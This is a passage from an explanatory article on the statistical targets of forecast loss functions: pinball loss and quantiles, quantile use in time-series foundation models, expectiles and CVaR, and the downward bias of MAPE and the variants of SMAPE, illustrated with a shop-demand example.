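Considering one unit at a time gives the same answer. The shop sells a fifth unit on one day in three, for an average gain of 3 × 1/3 = 1, and wastes it on the other days, for an average loss of 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. A sixth unit has an average gain of 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 and an average loss of 1 × 5/6 = 5/6, so the shop should buy the fifth unit but not the sixth.

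The shopkeeper doesn't need to know the costs precisely, because stocking five units is best whenever a missing unit costs between two and five times as much as a surplus one. For the product with Poisson demand and a mean of 0.4, the median is 0, but the quantile at τ = 0.75 is 1. Stocking one unit is better than stocking none once a lost sale costs slightly more than twice as much as a leftover unit.

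This result assumes that costs grow in proportion to the error. A fixed delivery fee breaks that assumption, as does a customer who finds an empty shelf and never comes back. If leftovers sell the next day, c_o is only the cost of keeping them overnight, and τ is much closer to 1. F must also describe demand, which past sales can understate. A shop that always stocks 5 records a sale of 5 on days when customers wanted 6, so upper quantiles estimated from those records will be too low.

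### Fitting quantiles to data

When F is unknown, quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, estimates quantiles from past data and lets them depend on other information, such as price or temperature. In the simplest version, the forecast for case i is a linear function of temperature, xᵢ = a + b·zᵢ, where zᵢ is the temperature that day. The analyst chooses a and b to minimise the total pinball loss over past cases. A share of about τ of the past outcomes then lies below the fitted line. If the forecast doesn't use zᵢ, the best a is the τ-quantile of the sample.

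An analyst can repeat this at several quantile levels. If ice cream sales vary more on hot days, the line for τ = 0.9 will be steeper than the line for τ = 0.1. A single regression line for the mean can't show this pattern.

Least squares has a formula for the best line because squared error is smooth. The pinball loss has a corner at zero error, but it is made of straight pieces, so the problem can be turned into a linear program. Write each gap yᵢ − xᵢ as uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are both zero or more. The task is then to

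minimise Σ [τuᵢ + (1 − τ)vᵢ] subject to yᵢ = a + b·zᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ.

At the minimum, uᵢ and vᵢ are never both positive, since subtracting the same amount from each would lower the total. So uᵢ is the shortfall and vᵢ the surplus. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software finds the exact minimum.

Neural networks have too many parameters and are too nonlinear for this, so their developers use gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the pinball loss with respect to the forecast x is −τ when the forecast is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. When the forecast equals the outcome, any value between these two can be used. Each training step therefore pushes low forecasts up with strength τ and high ones down with strength 1 − τ, however large the miss. The pushes cancel when the forecast is above the outcome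 in a share τ of cases, as a τ-quantile should be.

A network can produce many quantiles at once. *Beyond MSE* (2026) trained one network to forecast rain at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so that the upper levels would encourage it to learn the signs of heavy rain. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, give only one number by default (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, *Intermittent time series forecasting*, 2026). One remedy is to train a separate model for each quantile.

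### When fitted quantiles cross

The 90 per cent quantile can't be below the median, but separately fitted quantiles can break this rule because nothing links the fits. If the fits are straight lines with different slopes, they cross somewhere. For example, a fitted median of 2 + 0.5z and a fitted 90 per cent quantile of 4 + 0.3z cross at z = 10. At z = 12, the fitted median is 8 and the fitted 90 per cent quantile is only 7.6.

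The usual fix for crossing quantiles is to sort the fitted values at each z so that they increase with the quantile level. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) calls this rearrangement and explains it as a simulation in which you pick a level at random, take the fitted quantile at that level, repeat many times, and compute the quantiles of the results.

Sorting never raises the total pinball loss. If levels τ₁ < τ₂ have forecasts x₁ > x₂, swapping them lowers the sum of their losses by (τ₂ − τ₁)(x₁ − x₂), whatever the outcome. In the example, the reduction is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But sorting adds no information. Crossing usually means that there is little data in that region or that the model's shape is wrong there, and sorting the forecasts can hide this.

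### From many levels to a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges an entire predictive distribution against one outcome. It measures the squared gap between F and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, summed over all thresholds z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster puts all the probability on one number x, the score is the absolute error |x − y|.

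The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss averaged over every level from 0 to 1. This follows from Ehm and colleagues' decomposition of the pinball loss into a sum over thresholds. If the outcome is above a threshold z, each quantile at or below z incurs a penalty of τ at that threshold. These quantiles have levels from 0 to F(z), so their penalties add up to F(z)²/2. If the outcome is at or below z, each quantile above z incurs a penalty of 1 − τ, and adding these up from F(z) to 1 gives (1 − F(z))²/2. Doubling either result gives the squared gap in the formula.

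In practice forecasters average over a few levels, often 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If the shop reports its true distribution, the expected CRPS is 0.97, and twice the average pinball loss over those nine levels is 1.07. The second figure is too high because it omits the outermost levels, where the loss is smallest. More seriously, two forecasters with the same nine quantiles get the same score even if one has badly misjudged the chance of an extreme day.

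Two quantiles form an interval. For example, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles bound an 80 per cent interval, with a 10 per cent chance of an outcome beyond each end. For the shop, the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles are 2 and 5. The interval between them holds two thirds of the probability instead of the expected half, because demand comes in whole units.

The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, rescaled. For a 50 per cent interval, it equals the width plus 4 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. The shop's interval from 2 to 5 has an expected score of 4.33, while a narrower interval from 3 to 4 and a wider one from 1 to 6 both have an expected score of 5.

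Analysts can also measure the interval's coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Coverage alone is a weak test, because a forecaster could get 80 per cent coverage by giving a very wide interval on four days out of five and a very narrow one on the fifth.

These quantiles describe one day at a time. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that such forecasts can't determine the probability of events that span several days, such as total losses over a week, because that probability depends on whether bad days cluster. The daily quantiles also don't generally add up to the quantile of the total. If the shop's demand is independent from day to day, the 75 per cent quantile of two-day demand is 9, but the two daily quantiles add up to 10.

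### Foundation models for time series

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many varied series so that it can forecast a new one without further training. Quantile training became common among these models in 2025 and 2026. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the training losses of 19 of them. Six used the pinball loss: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TiRex, Kairos, YingLong and FlowState. All six include the level 0.5, so each estimates the median. Others, including the first version of Google's TimesFM, used squared error and so estimate the mean.

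Amazon's Chronos-2, from October 2025, includes quantile levels as extreme as 0.01 and 0.99 to cover rare events (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026). Its 90, 95 and 98 per cent intervals did best in 23 of 24 comparisons of interval score and coverage with other models that reach such levels. For a retail store that closed for a long period, the model gave very wide intervals without a calendar of opening days, but with the calendar it kept them narrow and anticipated the reopening.

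Datadog's Toto 2.0, from May 2026, predicts quantiles at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and sorts them to prevent crossing. Its predecessor fitted a mixture of bell-shaped curves. *Toto 2.0* (2026) explains that this became numerically unstable as the developers moved to larger models and broke down when predictions approached zero. *Timestral* (2026) describes a family of four models trained on 21 levels between 0.01 and 0.99. *MACROCAST* (2026) describes a model for economic data that uses nine levels. It leaves crossings uncorrected because the paper's results depend only on the median, which the paper scores by squared error even though that loss targets the mean.

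Google's TimesFM-3, which *OrderFusion+* (2026) dates to 31 August 2026, also outputs nine quantile levels. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested it and found that its widest possible interval is 80 per cent, because it outputs no level below 10 or above 90 per cent.

When a user wants a single number, most of these models give the median. *When, Not How Much* (2026) lists TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and Toto 2.0 among them, while Moirai-1.1, Moirai-MoE and Sundial give the mean of random samples. For series with many zeros, forecasting the median has the same drawback as using MAE, because median sales are 0 for a product that rarely sells.

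Averaging all nine of a model's quantile outputs gives a rough estimate of the mean, because the mean of a distribution is the average of its quantiles over all levels. For the Poisson product with mean 0.4, the quantiles at the six lowest levels are 0 and the other three are 1, so the average is 0.33. This is too low because no level above 0.9 represents the occasional sale of two or three units.

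*When, Not How Much* compared how well this average and the median identified the periods in which a rare event would occur, for seven models. The average was reliably better for all seven on the Favorita data and for four on the Amazon data. The gains were small, and most of the simple classifiers trained on the Favorita data did better than either. Nine quantiles evidently don't contain enough information to predict these events well.

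### Expectiles: the same idea with squared error

The two directions can have different rates under squared error too. The loss is then τ(y − x)² when the forecast is too low and (1 − τ)(x − y)² when it is too high. Newey and Powell named its best forecast the expectile in 1987. It is the x that satisfies

τ·E[(Y − x)₊] = (1 − τ)·E[(x − Y)₊],

where (·)₊ means that negative values count as zero. At τ = ½ the expected shortfall in units equals the expected surplus, and x is the mean.

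A quantile depends only on how often outcomes fall on each side of it, whereas an expectile also depends on how far away they are. At τ = 0.75 the shop's expectile is 4.3, the stock at which expected leftovers are three times the expected shortage. If the largest order were 12 instead of 6, the expectile would rise to 6.375, but the quantile would still be 5.

That makes expectiles useful when the size of a rare outcome matters, but they are harder to explain than quantiles. Most managers can check a statement like "Demand will be at or below 5 at least three days in four" against their records. An expectile doesn't correspond to a fixed share of days. Here, demand is below the expectile of 4.3 on two days in three, but that share would differ for another distribution at the same τ.

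Expectiles have a further advantage in finance. Risk managers call a risk measure coherent if, among other conditions, the risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Quantiles can violate that condition. Ziegel showed that every elicitable coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes is an expectile.

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk, also called expected shortfall, is the mean of the outcomes beyond a chosen quantile. It is coherent, but Gneiting showed that it is not elicitable.

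Like the variance, expected shortfall fails Osband's test on mixtures. Suppose portfolio A always loses 3, while portfolio B loses 6 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The average loss over the worst half of cases is 3 for both, since B's worst half is split equally between losses of 6 and 0. If a coin toss decides between the portfolios, the worst half consists of losses of 6 (probability 1/8) and 3 (probability 3/8), which average 3.75.

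Conditional value-at-risk is nevertheless closely tied to the pinball loss, since it equals the mean plus the lowest achievable expected pinball loss divided by 1 − τ. The shop's mean is 3.5 and its lowest expected pinball loss at τ = 0.75 is 0.54, so average demand over the busiest quarter of days is 3.5 + 0.54/0.25 ≈ 5.67. The quantile is the forecast that minimizes the expected loss, and conditional value-at-risk depends on the value of that minimum. Similarly, variance is the minimum expected squared error, which is reached at the mean.

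Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that a loss can score the pair, the quantile and the conditional value-at-risk together. Two other researchers, Frongillo and Kash, had conjectured that pairs of this kind were impossible. The mean and variance were a known exception, but only because reporting them is equivalent to reporting the means of Y and Y². Here is one of Fissler and Ziegel's losses, rewritten so that large outcomes are the bad ones, with q as the forecast of the quantile and c as the forecast of the average beyond it:

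L(q, c, y) = e^(−c) · [q + (y − q)₊/(1 − τ) − c − 1].

For any fixed c, the expected value of q + (y − q)₊/(1 − τ) is lowest when q is the τ-quantile, and its minimum is the true conditional value-at-risk, C. This leaves e^(−c)·(C − c − 1) to minimise over c. It falls as c rises towards C and rises afterwards, so the best c is C.

The result requires a unique quantile. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that the loss can only compare joint forecasts of the quantile and the average. A bank with an excellent estimate of the average can therefore score worse than a rival because its quantile estimate is poor. Fissler and Ziegel also left open which loss in the family to use, and different losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

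### Units and rare outcomes

The pinball loss is scale-dependent, so the biggest sellers dominate an average over many products unless the series are rescaled first. *Timestral* does this in training by computing the loss on normalised values.

Forecasts of extreme quantiles are harder to evaluate. At τ = 0.99, only one outcome in a hundred should exceed the forecast, and over 100 independent days there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution and a forecaster reports the 98 per cent quantile by mistake. Outcomes will exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, yet the expected pinball loss is only about 5 per cent higher. On at least 98 days in 100 the mistaken forecast has a slightly smaller loss, because the outcome is below both forecasts and the mistaken one is closer to it. The correct forecast has a lower expected loss only because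 of the rare days with very high outcomes. The average difference between the two losses would take roughly 2,500 independent days, almost seven years, to reach twice its standard error.

The same scarcity makes it hard to train a model at these levels. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that extrapolating from levels between 0.1 and 0.9 to the 1st or 99th percentile is unreliable. The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution, so that data from ordinary days also help to estimate the tail. Damato and colleagues tested three shapes on more than 40,000 series of intermittent demand. The Tweedie distribution, which combines a chance of zero with a long upper tail, gave the best estimates of the highest quantiles. At lower levels, the choice of shape made little difference.

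## MAPE: a median weighted towards small outcomes

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the outcome before averaging. For n forecasts xᵢ with outcomes yᵢ,

MAPE = (100/n) · Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / |yᵢ|.

The division removes the units of measurement, which is a large part of why businesses like MAPE. It also changes what the forecast estimates. The shop sells 3.5 items on an average day, but its best forecast under MAPE is 2.

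### Why businesses use it

A sales director can understand "we were off by 12 per cent" without knowing whether the product sells in tonnes or in single pieces. Percentages also suit quantities that people judge in relative terms. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) gives financial gains and losses as one example and prices as another, since customers sometimes react more to the relative size of a price change than to the amount.

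Gneiting collected four surveys of the measures businesses used. The share of respondents using absolute percentage error was 9 per cent in 1982, 52 per cent in 1995, 45 per cent in 2006 and 44 per cent in 2007. In the last three surveys, it was more widely used than either absolute or squared error.

Those figures are old, and later ones are less complete. SmartData Collective's *More forecasting benchmarks* reports a survey from about 2012 in which 67 per cent of respondents used MAPE or a version weighted by sales volume. The weighted version, which divides total absolute error by total demand, estimates a different quantity, so the 67 per cent overstates the use of plain MAPE. In a survey of planners by the consultancy Demand Planning LLC, 52 per cent used the weighted version. *Best MAPE formula to use for forecasting* (2018) cites survey data from a trade body, the Institute of Business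 Forecasting, that most companies use MAPE. According to Tichy's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error has served its duty and should now retire*, the research firm Gartner found in 2018 that MAPE was the most popular measure in sales and operations planning.

Tichy wants companies to drop MAPE because they now forecast small quantities, such as one product in one shop on one day, and MAPE values for these are very hard to judge. In the shop example, even a forecaster who knows the exact distribution of demand can't get the expected MAPE below 52 per cent. That is the best possible expected score there, but it would be terrible for a country's electricity consumption. SAS's *More on forecasting benchmarks* (2012) similarly warns that an industry benchmark may be trivial for one company to reach and impossible for another. It recommends comparing a company's MAPE with that of a simple model on the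 same data. Qu (2026), in *Beyond Forecast Accuracy*, adds that the same MAPE can have very different implications for a business depending on its industry and products.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. The 2006 survey suggested that the average MAPE of sales forecasts had risen from about 15 to 24 per cent over two decades, apparently because forecasters had become less familiar with forecasting techniques. In the practitioner journal Foresight (2025), Paul Goodwin points out that only 86 of 480 companies returned the questionnaire. He adds that companies were also launching more products over the period, which may have lowered sales per product, and low sales can inflate MAPE.

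### Deriving the target

The argument for absolute error carries over, except that raising the forecast x by a small amount h now changes the loss by h/y instead of h. A day with demand of 1 therefore counts six times as much as a day with demand of 6. The slope of the expected loss is

E[1/Y; Y ≤ x] − E[1/Y; Y > x],

where the first term averages 1/Y over all days but counts days with demand above x as zero, and the second does the reverse. The expected loss is lowest where the two terms balance, with half of the total weight on each side. That point is the median of a reweighted distribution. If Y has density f, the reweighted density is proportional to f(y)/y.

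| Demand | Weight 1/y | Share of total weight | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 13.6% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 10.2% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 8.2% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 6.8% | 100% |

The cumulative share passes one half at 2, so a forecast of 2 minimises expected MAPE, at 52 per cent. A forecast of 1 gives 59 per cent, 3 gives 61 per cent and the mean, 3.5, gives 71 per cent. A forecast of 5 gives 110 per cent, which is worse than forecasting zero, where the error is 100 per cent every day.

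With the costs from the newsvendor example, a shopkeeper who stocks the MAPE forecast of 2 has an expected cost of 5.17 a day, compared with 2.17 for stocking 5.

The optimum need not be unique. De Myttenaere and colleagues give an example in which outcomes 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Half the total weight lies on the first outcome, so every forecast from 1 to 2 has the minimum expected MAPE of 40 per cent.

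Gneiting proves a general result that covers MAPE and several of its relatives. Take any loss L and multiply it by a weight w(y) that depends only on the outcome. Then

E[w(Y) · L(x, Y)] = E[w(Y)] · E_w[L(x, Y)],

where E_w is the average under a distribution whose density is proportional to w(y)f(y). The factor E[w(Y)] doesn't depend on x, so the best forecast is the one that L alone would have under the reweighted distribution. For MAPE, L is the absolute error and w(y) is 1/y. The weighted median is therefore elicitable, and MAPE is consistent for it. Gneiting's objection is that few people would ask for this statistic, and that it tends to support "severe underforecasts" compared with the mean or the median.

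### How far below the mean

The size of the shift depends on how much demand varies relative to its usual level. If demand is lognormal, its logarithm follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, and its mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). Dividing the density by y gives another lognormal with the same σ, whose median is the MAPE optimum and equals the original median times e^(−σ²).

The table shows the results for a median demand of 100.

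| σ | Mean | MAPE optimum | Percentile of the optimum | Expected MAPE at the mean | Expected MAPE at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.5 | 99.0 | 46th | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.3 | 104.6 | 91.4 | 38th | 26% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 138 | 53 | 21st | 115% | 58% |

With σ = 0.8, demand exceeds the forecast that minimises expected MAPE on nearly four days in five. Forecasting the mean gives an expected MAPE of 115 per cent, which is worse than the 100 per cent from forecasting zero every day.

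With σ = 0.1, the optimum is only 1.5 per cent below the mean, so MAPE does little harm when forecasting a series like this. De Myttenaere and colleagues mention, as a typical use of MAPE, a contest in forecasting electricity consumption, a quantity known to stay far above zero.

As the percentile column also shows, a company that tunes all its forecasts by MAPE in effect forecasts a different quantile for each product, with lower quantiles for more erratic products. This is a problem because erratic products often need the most safety stock.

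### Which errors cost more

MAPE treats errors of equal size around a given outcome the same. If demand turns out to be 4, forecasts of 2 and 6 both have an error of 50 per cent. The asymmetry people often attribute to MAPE is in how large the errors can get. When neither demand nor the forecast can be negative, a forecast that is too low has an error of at most 100 per cent, but there is no limit for one that is too high. For example, the error is 90 per cent for a forecast of a tenth of the outcome and 900 per cent for a forecast of ten times the outcome.

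The forecaster, however, has to choose a forecast before knowing the outcome. If the shop forecasts 3.5 and demand is 1, the error is 250 per cent. If demand is 6, the error is 42 per cent, although the forecast misses by 2.5 units both times. High forecasts are risky because demand, the denominator, is small on the days when they are too high.

According to issue 78 of Foresight, Scott Armstrong noted the asymmetry about forty years ago, and it may give forecasters an incentive to forecast low. In an op-ed in the previous issue, Patrick Bower, a supply-chain director, calls the influence of metric asymmetry a myth. About twenty years ago, he led a consulting team that analysed demand at several businesses, and all of them forecast too high, whichever accuracy measure they used. He attributes this to the optimism of sales and marketing staff, and to planners who added up the expected effects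 of several promotions without allowing for overlap. He also found that some teams deliberately kept forecasts high to delay bad news or protect a budget, and a few kept them low to beat them later. He saw no link to the accuracy measure in any of these cases, and suspects that few people in sales or marketing could explain how the measure works.

Bower may well be right about how people behave, and his account is a useful warning against blaming the measure for every biased forecast. But MAPE can also affect the forecasts of people who don't know its formula. If a program fits twenty models and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE, it will tend to keep one that forecasts low, whatever anyone intends. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, makes this claim about choosing between competing methods. For the shop, a model that always forecasts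 2 has a lower MAPE than one that always forecasts 3.5, but over a year it predicts sales of 730 units when the expected total is about 1,278.

*Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compares ways of combining analysts' forecasts of stock prices. Methods that always gave a lower figure than the mean or the median generally scored better under percentage errors. This doesn't require analysts to game the measure. Bower's statement that accuracy measures "do not promote under- or overforecasting" is therefore too strong, at least where a company uses the measure to choose its models. His consulting evidence doesn't settle the matter, because optimism could outweigh a downward pull from MAPE without removing it.

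### Zeros and values close to zero

Small outcomes dominate the average even when they are above zero. If a forecaster is off by 10 per cent on 99 days and forecasts 50 on a day when demand is 1, the error on that day is 4,900 per cent and the MAPE for all 100 days is 59 per cent.

*Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) constructs a similar case with predictions for areas of different sizes. In the first scenario, every area has an error of 2 per cent. In the second, the errors shrink everywhere except in the smallest area, and MAPE rises to 2.5. In the third, most errors shrink but the error in the largest area grows sharply, and MAPE falls to 1.97. A loss that takes size into account ranks the three scenarios in the opposite order, with values of 11.08, 2.9 and 18.19. Someone who cares about the total would probably prefer the loss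 that accounts for size, while someone who cares equally about each area might prefer MAPE.

Percentage error is undefined when the outcome is exactly zero, as is common in intermittent series. *Foundation or Formula?* simulated one kind of series with a 0.3 probability of demand in each period, and tested forecasts over 12 periods. The chance that a test window contains no zeros is 0.3¹², about one in two million. The study kept its other series well above zero, partly so that percentage errors would be defined, and relied mainly on a scaled error.

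The expected MAPE can be infinite even if the outcome is never exactly zero. De Myttenaere and colleagues show that if the probability of an outcome between 0 and ε shrinks in proportion to ε, as it does for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, every forecast above zero has an infinite expected MAPE. If the probability shrinks like ε², the expectation is finite. In the infinite case the best forecast is zero, which has a MAPE of 100 per cent whatever the outcome. The MAPE of a sample from such data is still finite, because no outcome is exactly zero, but it tends to keep growing as more data arrive. The asset value in Gneiting's simulation also gives every forecast above zero an infinite expected MAPE, so the best forecast there is zero.

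Analysts handle zeros in several ways, and each way estimates a different quantity. Suppose the shop has no customers on one day in ten, and on the other days demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. The mean is now 3.15 and the median is 3.

| Repair | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Leave out the days with zero demand | 2 |
| Replace denominators below 0.0000001 with that number | 0 |
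| Add 0.1 to every denominator | 0 |
| Add 1 to every denominator | 1 |
| Add 10 to every denominator | 3 |

Leaving out the zeros gives a forecast for days on which something sells, which can be far too high for a slow product. If demand is Poisson with mean 0.4, as in the earlier example, the best forecast becomes 1, two and a half times average demand. The software package behind DigiMatChem's *mean_absolute_percentage_error* drops outcomes below 0.00001, and its documentation warns that the score then doesn't represent all the data.

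A tiny constant in the denominator instead gives every zero a huge weight, which pulls the best forecast down to zero. A large constant makes the weights nearly equal, so the best forecast is again roughly the ordinary median. Between these extremes, the forecast depends on the constant, and there is seldom a good reason to choose one value over another.

Standard software generally sets a tiny floor for the denominator. According to scikit-learn's *mean_absolute_percentage_error*, the function returns a large value instead of infinity when an outcome is zero. In its example, outcomes of 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 with forecasts of 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8 give a MAPE of about 113 trillion, expressed as a fraction, not a percentage. Almost all of it comes from the second forecast, which missed by 0.1. The floor is 2⁻⁵², about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, according to an answer in Stack Overflow's *sklearn ver 0.24 MAPE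 what is eps* (2021). TorchMetrics' *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE)* documents the same kind of rule, and Keras' *metric_mean_absolute_percentage_error* gives a default floor of 10⁻⁷. The second forecast alone would have an error of one million under the Keras floor and about 450 trillion under scikit-learn's.

The effect on a fitted model is easier to miss than an absurd score. With a floor of 10⁻⁷, a day of zero demand has a weight of ten million, and a day with any sales has a weight of at most 1. A single zero among fewer than ten million days therefore makes zero the best constant forecast.

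### Temperatures and other scales without a true zero

MAPE has no sensible meaning for temperatures in Celsius. If the forecast is 3°C and the outcome is 1°C, the error is 200 per cent. For the same temperatures, the error is 11 per cent in Fahrenheit (37.4 and 33.8 degrees) and 0.7 per cent in kelvins. The error is undefined when the outcome is 0°C, although that temperature has no special significance for the forecast.

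The best forecast changes too. If the temperature is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6°C, the calculation is the same as for the shop, and the best forecast is 2°C. In Fahrenheit the six weights are nearly equal, and the best forecast is 37.4°F, which is 3°C. The forecast changes because converting to Fahrenheit moves the zero, whereas changing from units to boxes of six only rescales the outcomes.

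Profits, growth rates and net flows have a true zero but can be negative. MAPE weights each absolute error by 1/|y|, so outcomes near zero, whether positive or negative, count most and pull the best forecast towards zero. A company forecasting a profit that could be slightly positive or slightly negative would learn little from a percentage error.

### Fitting a model by MAPE

Any program that fits a median regression with weights can also minimise MAPE. De Myttenaere and colleagues prove that the two problems are the same, because |xᵢ − yᵢ|/|yᵢ| is an absolute error with a fixed weight of 1/|yᵢ|. For a linear model, the linear program from quantile regression needs only a new objective:

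minimise Σ (uᵢ + vᵢ)/|yᵢ|,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are again the shortfall and the surplus for case i. In a neural network the weights determine how hard each case pushes the forecast. A day with demand of 1 pushes with strength 1 and a day with demand of 100 with strength 0.01, whatever the size of the miss.

They also show that a model fitted this way approaches the lowest achievable MAPE as the data grow, provided that the model becomes more flexible at a suitable rate and that outcomes stay at least some fixed distance from zero. The corresponding theory for absolute error requires outcomes to have an upper limit instead. In practice, an analyst who fits by MAPE should worry about very small outcomes, much as one who fits by absolute error worries about very large ones.

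Fitting by MAPE makes sense if a low MAPE is really the goal, since the training loss then matches the evaluation measure. The forecasts will still be too low for planning stock or revenue. If demand is lognormal with the same σ everywhere, multiplying the forecasts by e^(1.5σ²) recovers the mean. But σ usually varies between products and seasons, so a single correction factor won't work for all of them.

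### Squaring, changing the denominator and taking logarithms

Squaring the percentage error makes the shift larger. Multiplying out the square gives

E[(x − Y)²/Y²] = x² · E[1/Y²] − 2x · E[1/Y] + 1,

which is lowest at x = E[1/Y]/E[1/Y²]. Gneiting credits this result to Park and Stefanski (1998). It is the mean of the distribution after reweighting by 1/y², and for the shop it is 1.64, lower even than the MAPE optimum of 2.

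Some people divide by the forecast instead, which avoids the problem of zero outcomes. *Best MAPE formula to use for forecasting* argues for dividing by the outcome, because the purpose is to measure how far the forecast deviated from what happened. A stronger reason is that, with the forecast x in the denominator, a forecaster can make the denominator bigger by forecasting more. The best forecast under |x − y|/x is the median after reweighting by y, which for the shop is 5. The error is below 100 per cent when the forecast is too high, but has no upper limit when it is too low. Consistent with this, higher combinations ranked better under these relative errors in the comparison of stock-price forecasts. For the square of a normal variable, as in Gneiting's simulation, the best forecast under relative error is 2.37 times the mean.

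Tofallis proposes replacing the percentage error with the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and the outcome, log(x/y). Forecasts of twice the outcome and half the outcome then have errors of the same size, whereas their percentage errors are 100 and 50 per cent. The forecast that minimises the average squared logarithm satisfies log x = E[log Y], so x is the geometric mean. Tofallis proves that regression models fitted in this way also estimate the geometric mean. In his simulations with multiplicative noise, where the scatter grew with the size of the values, the log measure was far better than MAPE at choosing between models.

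Space scientists have had a similar problem with MAPE when modelling the Earth's radiation belts. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends two measures based on the same ratio: the median log accuracy ratio for bias and the median symmetric accuracy for the size of errors.

The geometric mean is more familiar than the MAPE optimum. In the lognormal example it equals the median, 100, while the MAPE optimum is 53 and the mean is 138. Logarithms don't solve the problem of zeros either, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The table compares these losses for the shop and for lognormal demand with a median of 100 and σ = 0.8.

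| Loss | Target | Shop | Lognormal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared percentage error, (x − y)²/y² | E[1/Y]/E[1/Y²] | 1.64 | 38 |
| Absolute percentage error, ∣x − y∣/y | median, reweighted by 1/y | 2 | 53 |
| Squared log ratio, (log(x/y))² | geometric mean | 2.99 | 100 |
| Squared error, (x − y)² | mean | 3.5 | 138 |
| Absolute relative error, ∣x − y∣/x | median, reweighted by y | 5 | 190 |
| Squared relative error, (x − y)²/x² | E[Y²]/E[Y] | 4.33 | 261 |

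## SMAPE: bounded, but with an obscure target

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome, where MAPE divides by the outcome alone. For one forecast the loss is

L(x, y) = 2|x − y| / (|x| + |y|).

SMAPE can't exceed 2, or 200 per cent, so a single day with tiny sales no longer dominates the average. But putting the forecast in the denominator makes the target much harder to describe. The shop's best forecast under SMAPE is 4, which is twice the MAPE optimum and half a unit above the mean.

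### Several formulas with one name

Scott Armstrong proposed the first version of SMAPE, the "adjusted MAPE", in 1985 to remove MAPE's asymmetry. Later authors changed the formula, often without mentioning him. The statistician Rob Hyndman traced the changes in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, and found mistakes at almost every stage. The table leaves out the factor of 100 that turns the scores into percentages.

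| Version | Formula | Outcome 100, forecast 110 | Outcome 3, forecast −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) | 2∣x − y∣ / (x + y) | 0.095 | −14 |
| Flores (1986) | ∣x − y∣ / (x + y) | 0.048 | −7 |
| Makridakis (1993) | 2∣x − y∣ / ∣x + y∣ | 0.095 | 14 |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | 2∣x − y∣ / (∣x∣ + ∣y∣) | 0.095 | 2 |

Apart from Flores's factor of one half, the versions agree whenever the forecast and the outcome are both positive. Armstrong gave the range of his measure as 0 to 200 per cent, but it is unbounded in both directions because its denominator can be negative or very close to zero. A forecast of −4 for an outcome of 3 gets a negative score, which would improve the forecaster's average. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, point out that negative values are odd for a supposedly absolute error.

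The difference mattered in the M3 competition, which compared forecasting methods on 3,003 series, because some of the forecasts were negative even though all the data were positive. The competition's report, published in 2000, used a denominator without absolute values. Hyndman could not reproduce the published scores with any of the definitions.

Chen and Yang's version, from an unpublished working paper, is the only one in the table that always stays between 0 and 2, and it is the one used from here on. Scores on a 0-to-1 scale need doubling to match it. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025), which scores answers to questions about time, uses the halved form, so its maximum SMAPE is 100 per cent. The permetrics library offers four variants, documented in *SMAPE*. A reported SMAPE of 30 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

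### Which errors it treats alike

SMAPE doesn't change if you swap the forecast and the outcome. Forecasting 100 when demand is 50 gives an error of 66.7 per cent, and so does forecasting 50 when demand is 100. MAPE gives 100 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second. For this reason, Infor's *Error Analysis*, the documentation for a planning product, recommends SMAPE for choosing between forecasting methods.

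But those two days have different demand. On any one day the outcome is fixed, so the relevant comparison is between different forecasts for the same outcome. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) showed in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE* that SMAPE then penalizes over-forecasts and under-forecasts of the same size differently, while MAPE penalizes them equally. The table gives the errors for an outcome of 100.

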